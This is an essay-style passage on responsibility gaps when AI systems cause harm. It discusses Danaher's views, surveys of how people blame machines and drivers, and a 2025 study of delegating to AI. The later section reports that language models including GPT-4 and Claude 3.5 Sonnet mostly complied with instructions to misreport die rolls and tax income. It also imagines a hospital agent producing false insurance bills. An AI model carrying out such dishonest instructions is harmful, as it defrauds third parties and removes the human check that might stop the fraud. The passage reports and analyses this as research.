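Da Silva also objects that vicarious liability imposes costs on people who, by assumption, are not morally responsible. This objection is weaker when a company pays. A developer that profits from selling the system can reasonably be asked to pay for the system's errors, even if it did nothing wrong, and it can buy insurance and include the premium in its price. The objection is much stronger when an individual pays. Vasquez and the clerk with 400 bookings to approve had "some control, but not complete control", so a law that made such people liable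 would create moral crumple zones. The liability should fall on the organisation that decided how much control they had.

The law can do more about blame by imposing duties before harm occurs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever the government automates decisions, it explain the process in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended creating a body to audit such systems and changing the law so that former agency heads could face disciplinary findings. If a hospital had similar duties, a manager who ignored them without a good excuse would be careless, and the family could rightly blame that manager.

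In Da Silva's terms, such a duty prevents a gap rather than filling one, because it ensures that someone is responsible in the first place. But it makes someone responsible only when they break it. If a hospital followed every rule, a family might still get compensation but would have nobody to blame.

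## Is it bad if nobody can be blamed?

A family that has received compensation may still want someone to blame. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if nobody deserves blame. John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, has defended two views that seem to conflict. He argued in 2016 that people's unmet wish to punish someone could do damage, and in 2022 that society should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap.

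### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that robots will create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. When people suffer harm, he argues, they look for a culprit, and robots will cause more and more of the harm. Robots lack the understanding and intentions that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher sets compensation aside because he thinks strict liability or public insurance funds could provide it.

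He relies partly on psychology. In experiments, people will accept a personal loss to punish those who break a group's rules, and they base the punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on what would deter others. Punishing an organisation doesn't seem to satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and didn't think fines for the banks were enough.

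Someone who believes in retribution could object that nothing has gone wrong here, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher agrees, but he is describing a mismatch between people's desire to punish and what anyone deserves. Da Silva distinguishes retribution gaps from responsibility gaps because people can want to punish even where, on reflection, nobody ought to be responsible.

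People may satisfy the urge by punishing a scapegoat. Danaher discusses the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the atrocities. Making executives answer for everything their robots do, the way commanders answer for their troops, could produce similar injustices. Companies could also exploit the urge. In a 2006 study, people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, so a manufacturer might make its robots seem independent to deflect blame.

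The other danger is to the rule of law. Some legal theorists think people lose trust in courts that depart too far from their sense of justice, and may then take matters into their own hands. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. These attacks fell far short of a breakdown of law, and some of the attackers may just have disliked the vans. Danaher's critics reply that people can learn to control their retributive feelings, and that a conflict between those feelings and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions.

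Danaher also sees an opportunity, because if robots often cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, people may become more willing to consider responses that aim to reduce harm instead.

### Choices nobody should have to make

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) considers choices in which a person must neglect one serious obligation to meet another. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, each of whom will die without it. A doctor who gives it to one patient fails in her obligation to the other.

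Some philosophers deny that such choices are tragic. They say that the doctor can't have a duty to save both patients, since that is impossible, or that her duty is to save the one who would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. Someone who learns that her wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over one in New York may go on wishing she had seen New York. Danaher and Williams think moral conflicts are like the choice of holiday, so the doctor will still feel that she owed something to the patient she let die. Danaher adds that his argument may work even if the conflict only seems impossible to resolve, since the doctor would suffer either way.

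He describes three ways of coping:

- *Illusionism* means persuading oneself that the choice was not tragic. The doctor might decide that a scoring rule gives the one right answer. This spares her guilt and lets her get on with her work, but it is self-deception and may not survive a meeting with the dead patient's family.
- *Delegation* means getting someone or something else to choose, such as a colleague or a coin. This spares the doctor, but a colleague then bears the burden. Danaher's example is Facebook's moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to.
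- *Responsibilisation* means making the choice oneself and accepting responsibility for it. The doctor faces the truth and develops her moral judgement, but she may suffer badly, and other people may punish her for a decision that had no good outcome.

A machine could make a tragic choice without suffering. Danaher thinks that delegating such choices therefore reduces the suffering they cause, but only if people don't then look for someone to hold responsible. He recommends leaving some responsibility gaps open, but only when the choice is tragic and the system is reliable and takes the competing values into account. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

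Since a coin doesn't suffer either, it is fair to ask why the hospital doesn't flip one instead of using a sophisticated machine. Danaher accepts that a lottery is sometimes the best method, particularly when the claims on each side are equal. But a lottery would ignore most of what matters when a health service has to divide its budget among many hospitals.

Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection, that people who delegate a decision remain as responsible for the outcome as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field. They can sensibly ask an arbitrator to decide, and they can be blameless for doing so even if the arbitrator divides the field badly. He also argues that nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegating the choice doesn't remove any responsibility that someone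 ought to bear.

That last reply undermines Danaher's claim that the gap is worth welcoming. If the doctor would not deserve blame for giving the ventilator to the younger patient, nobody escapes deserved blame when a machine makes the same choice. But the older patient's family may lose an explanation. They might accept that nobody was at fault and still want to know why the other patient got the ventilator, which a doctor could have told them. The hospital could also protect its doctors from unfair blame without a machine, by publishing a rule and asking a committee to apply it. Danaher could fairly answer that the committee's members would then suffer the distress of choosing instead of the doctors.

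Another objection is that people will hide behind machines. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system helped advertisers reach people with anti-Semitic interests. Facebook controlled the system and made money from it, but blamed its complexity for what had happened, while promising to change the company's practices. Danaher says that before institutions delegate a choice, they should show openly that it really is tragic. He would use social insurance to compensate people who suffer serious, unexpected harm.

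Machines can also make tragic choices harder to ignore. A doctor may never say how much weight she gives a patient's age, but a programmer who writes a rule for allocating ventilators has to state that weight as a number. Danaher replies that developers can instead train a system to combine many considerations without revealing how it weighs them, and that this is sometimes better.

This is the least convincing part of his argument. A hospital that prefers a system because nobody can see how it trades one patient's life against another's is practising illusionism. Danaher requires that the system take the right values into account, but the hospital would struggle to check this. If the system had learned to put disabled patients last, the hospital might mistake discrimination for a tragic choice.

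### Whom people blame

Experiments support Danaher's claim that people look for someone to punish, but also suggest that people are willing to blame a machine. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 people in the United States about harm in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, working alone or under supervision.

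On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48 on average and the humans' at 2.34. Their average wish to punish was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Yet they rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54. Most also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or provide retribution, and they opposed letting machines own the assets needed to pay damages.

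Participants also blamed the people and companies around the machine. When it worked without supervision, they held its supervisor less responsible but held other parties, such as its manufacturer, more responsible. Matthias thought that a machine's independence weakens its maker's responsibility, but these participants seem to have reacted the opposite way, perhaps because they thought a company that releases an independent machine should answer for it.

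People find punishing a machine less satisfying than punishing a person, according to Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*. Their participants judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them, but felt that less justice had been done than when the wrongdoer was human. This fits Danaher's prediction that people who blame robots will tend to be disappointed by the result.

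When a person and a machine share a task, it matters who made the mistake. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100. For machine drivers, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that designed it.

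In the first of five studies, with 786 participants, the researchers compared two kinds of crash. In one, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher than the other, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both drivers were at fault, but participants rated the human about 17 points above the machine.

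They also judged the machine less harshly when it had a human partner. As main driver, it scored 68 with a machine as second driver and 57 with a human one, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

The difference between humans and machines was much smaller in some later studies. It was about 11 points when 375 participants read realistic newspaper reports, and under 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who rated both drivers in the upper sixties. The bias therefore seems real but may be slight among the general public.

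Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when the driver was also careless, and suggest national safety rules may be necessary. The Miami jury in the Tesla case did put most of the fault on the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay large punitive damages.

People may blame a driver who had little chance of preventing a crash, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most.

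### Cheating through a machine

Danaher's defence of delegation concerns people who face a terrible choice, but people can also use delegation to do something they know is wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a series of experiments that tested this with a simple game.

Each participant saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them for money, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest participant would average about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would make 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, instructed in one of three ways.

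| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chooses past reports that are honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

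Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Participants who gave the machine rules had to tell it to report, for example, a 2 as a 6 in order to cheat, while those who used the dial only had to ask for profit. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. Some participants may have treated the dial as an ordinary setting in a game, but changing its labels made little difference to the results.

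In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them used the machine, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Dishonest people's preference for machines can't explain the original result, because the researchers decided who would use one in that experiment.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human assistant and for a language model. People did not ask the model to cheat noticeably more often than they asked the human, but the model complied much more often. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that when the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. Human assistants complied 42 percent of the time,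 even though they could earn a bonus by complying. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61 percent and 26 percent.

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly obeyed. All four are now old, and current models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

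So delegating to AI can cause harm. Suppose a hospital manager wants to bill insurers for scans that nobody performed. If she asks a clerk to do it, the clerk may refuse or report her. If she instead tells an AI agent to "maximise income", she may never have to mention false bills, and there is no clerk whose conscience might stop the fraud.

The manager is still responsible, though. If she hoped the agent would cheat, she is to blame for the false bills, and if she suspected it might and didn't check, she was at least reckless. Likewise, anyone in the die-roll game who set the dial to profit in the hope of false reports was responsible for them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that delegation encourages wrongdoing than that it creates responsibility gaps.

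They don't refute Danaher either. Reporting a die roll is not a tragic choice, because everyone knows the right answer. But managers who want to cut costs can often describe their decision as tragic, and the opaque systems that Danaher sometimes prefers would let them stay as comfortably vague as the dial did. Making managers answer in advance for whatever an agent does would remove one temptation, but that might not be enough if people like vague instructions mainly because they can still think well of themselves.

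### What opinions about blame can prove

The definition of a responsibility gap determines whether surveys can help show that such gaps exist. If the definition depends on robust intuitions, as Da Silva holds, then what people think about blame is part of the evidence.

The experiments on blame test this poorly because they mostly measure how people divide blame among the available candidates. In the crashes that Awad and colleagues described to participants, at least one driver had always made a mistake. A better test would describe a hospital where everyone was careful, but the sorting system missed an obvious tumour and the patient died. Researchers could ask participants how much blame the death calls for and how much each person deserves, then compare the answers with those for a flood and for a careless radiologist. If participants still thought that blame was missing after they understood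 how careful everyone had been, the pessimists would have some support. If the feeling faded, it would look more like the understandable anger of people who have lost someone in a flood.

Even a clear result would not settle the question, because Da Silva also wants the intuitions to be plausibly justified. Some of the intuitions in the experiments look doubtful. People blamed drivers they knew could do little, and wanted to punish machines they considered barely aware of anything.

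Other philosophers think responsibility depends on moral facts, such as whether a person had enough control and knowledge, whatever the public believes. On that view, a survey can't show that there is a responsibility gap, just as an opinion poll can't show that a defendant is guilty. *Responsibility gaps and technology* presents a rival view, that our practices of blaming people determine who is responsible. People who hold this view will take the surveys more seriously, but they will still need a way to separate fair resentment from scapegoating.

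Even if only moral facts count, the experiments still help predict what people will do. A hospital whose AI booking agent makes a fatal mistake can expect the public to blame the clerk who approved the booking, perhaps more than she deserves. The hospital can prepare by publishing how many bookings it gave her to check each day and who set that number.
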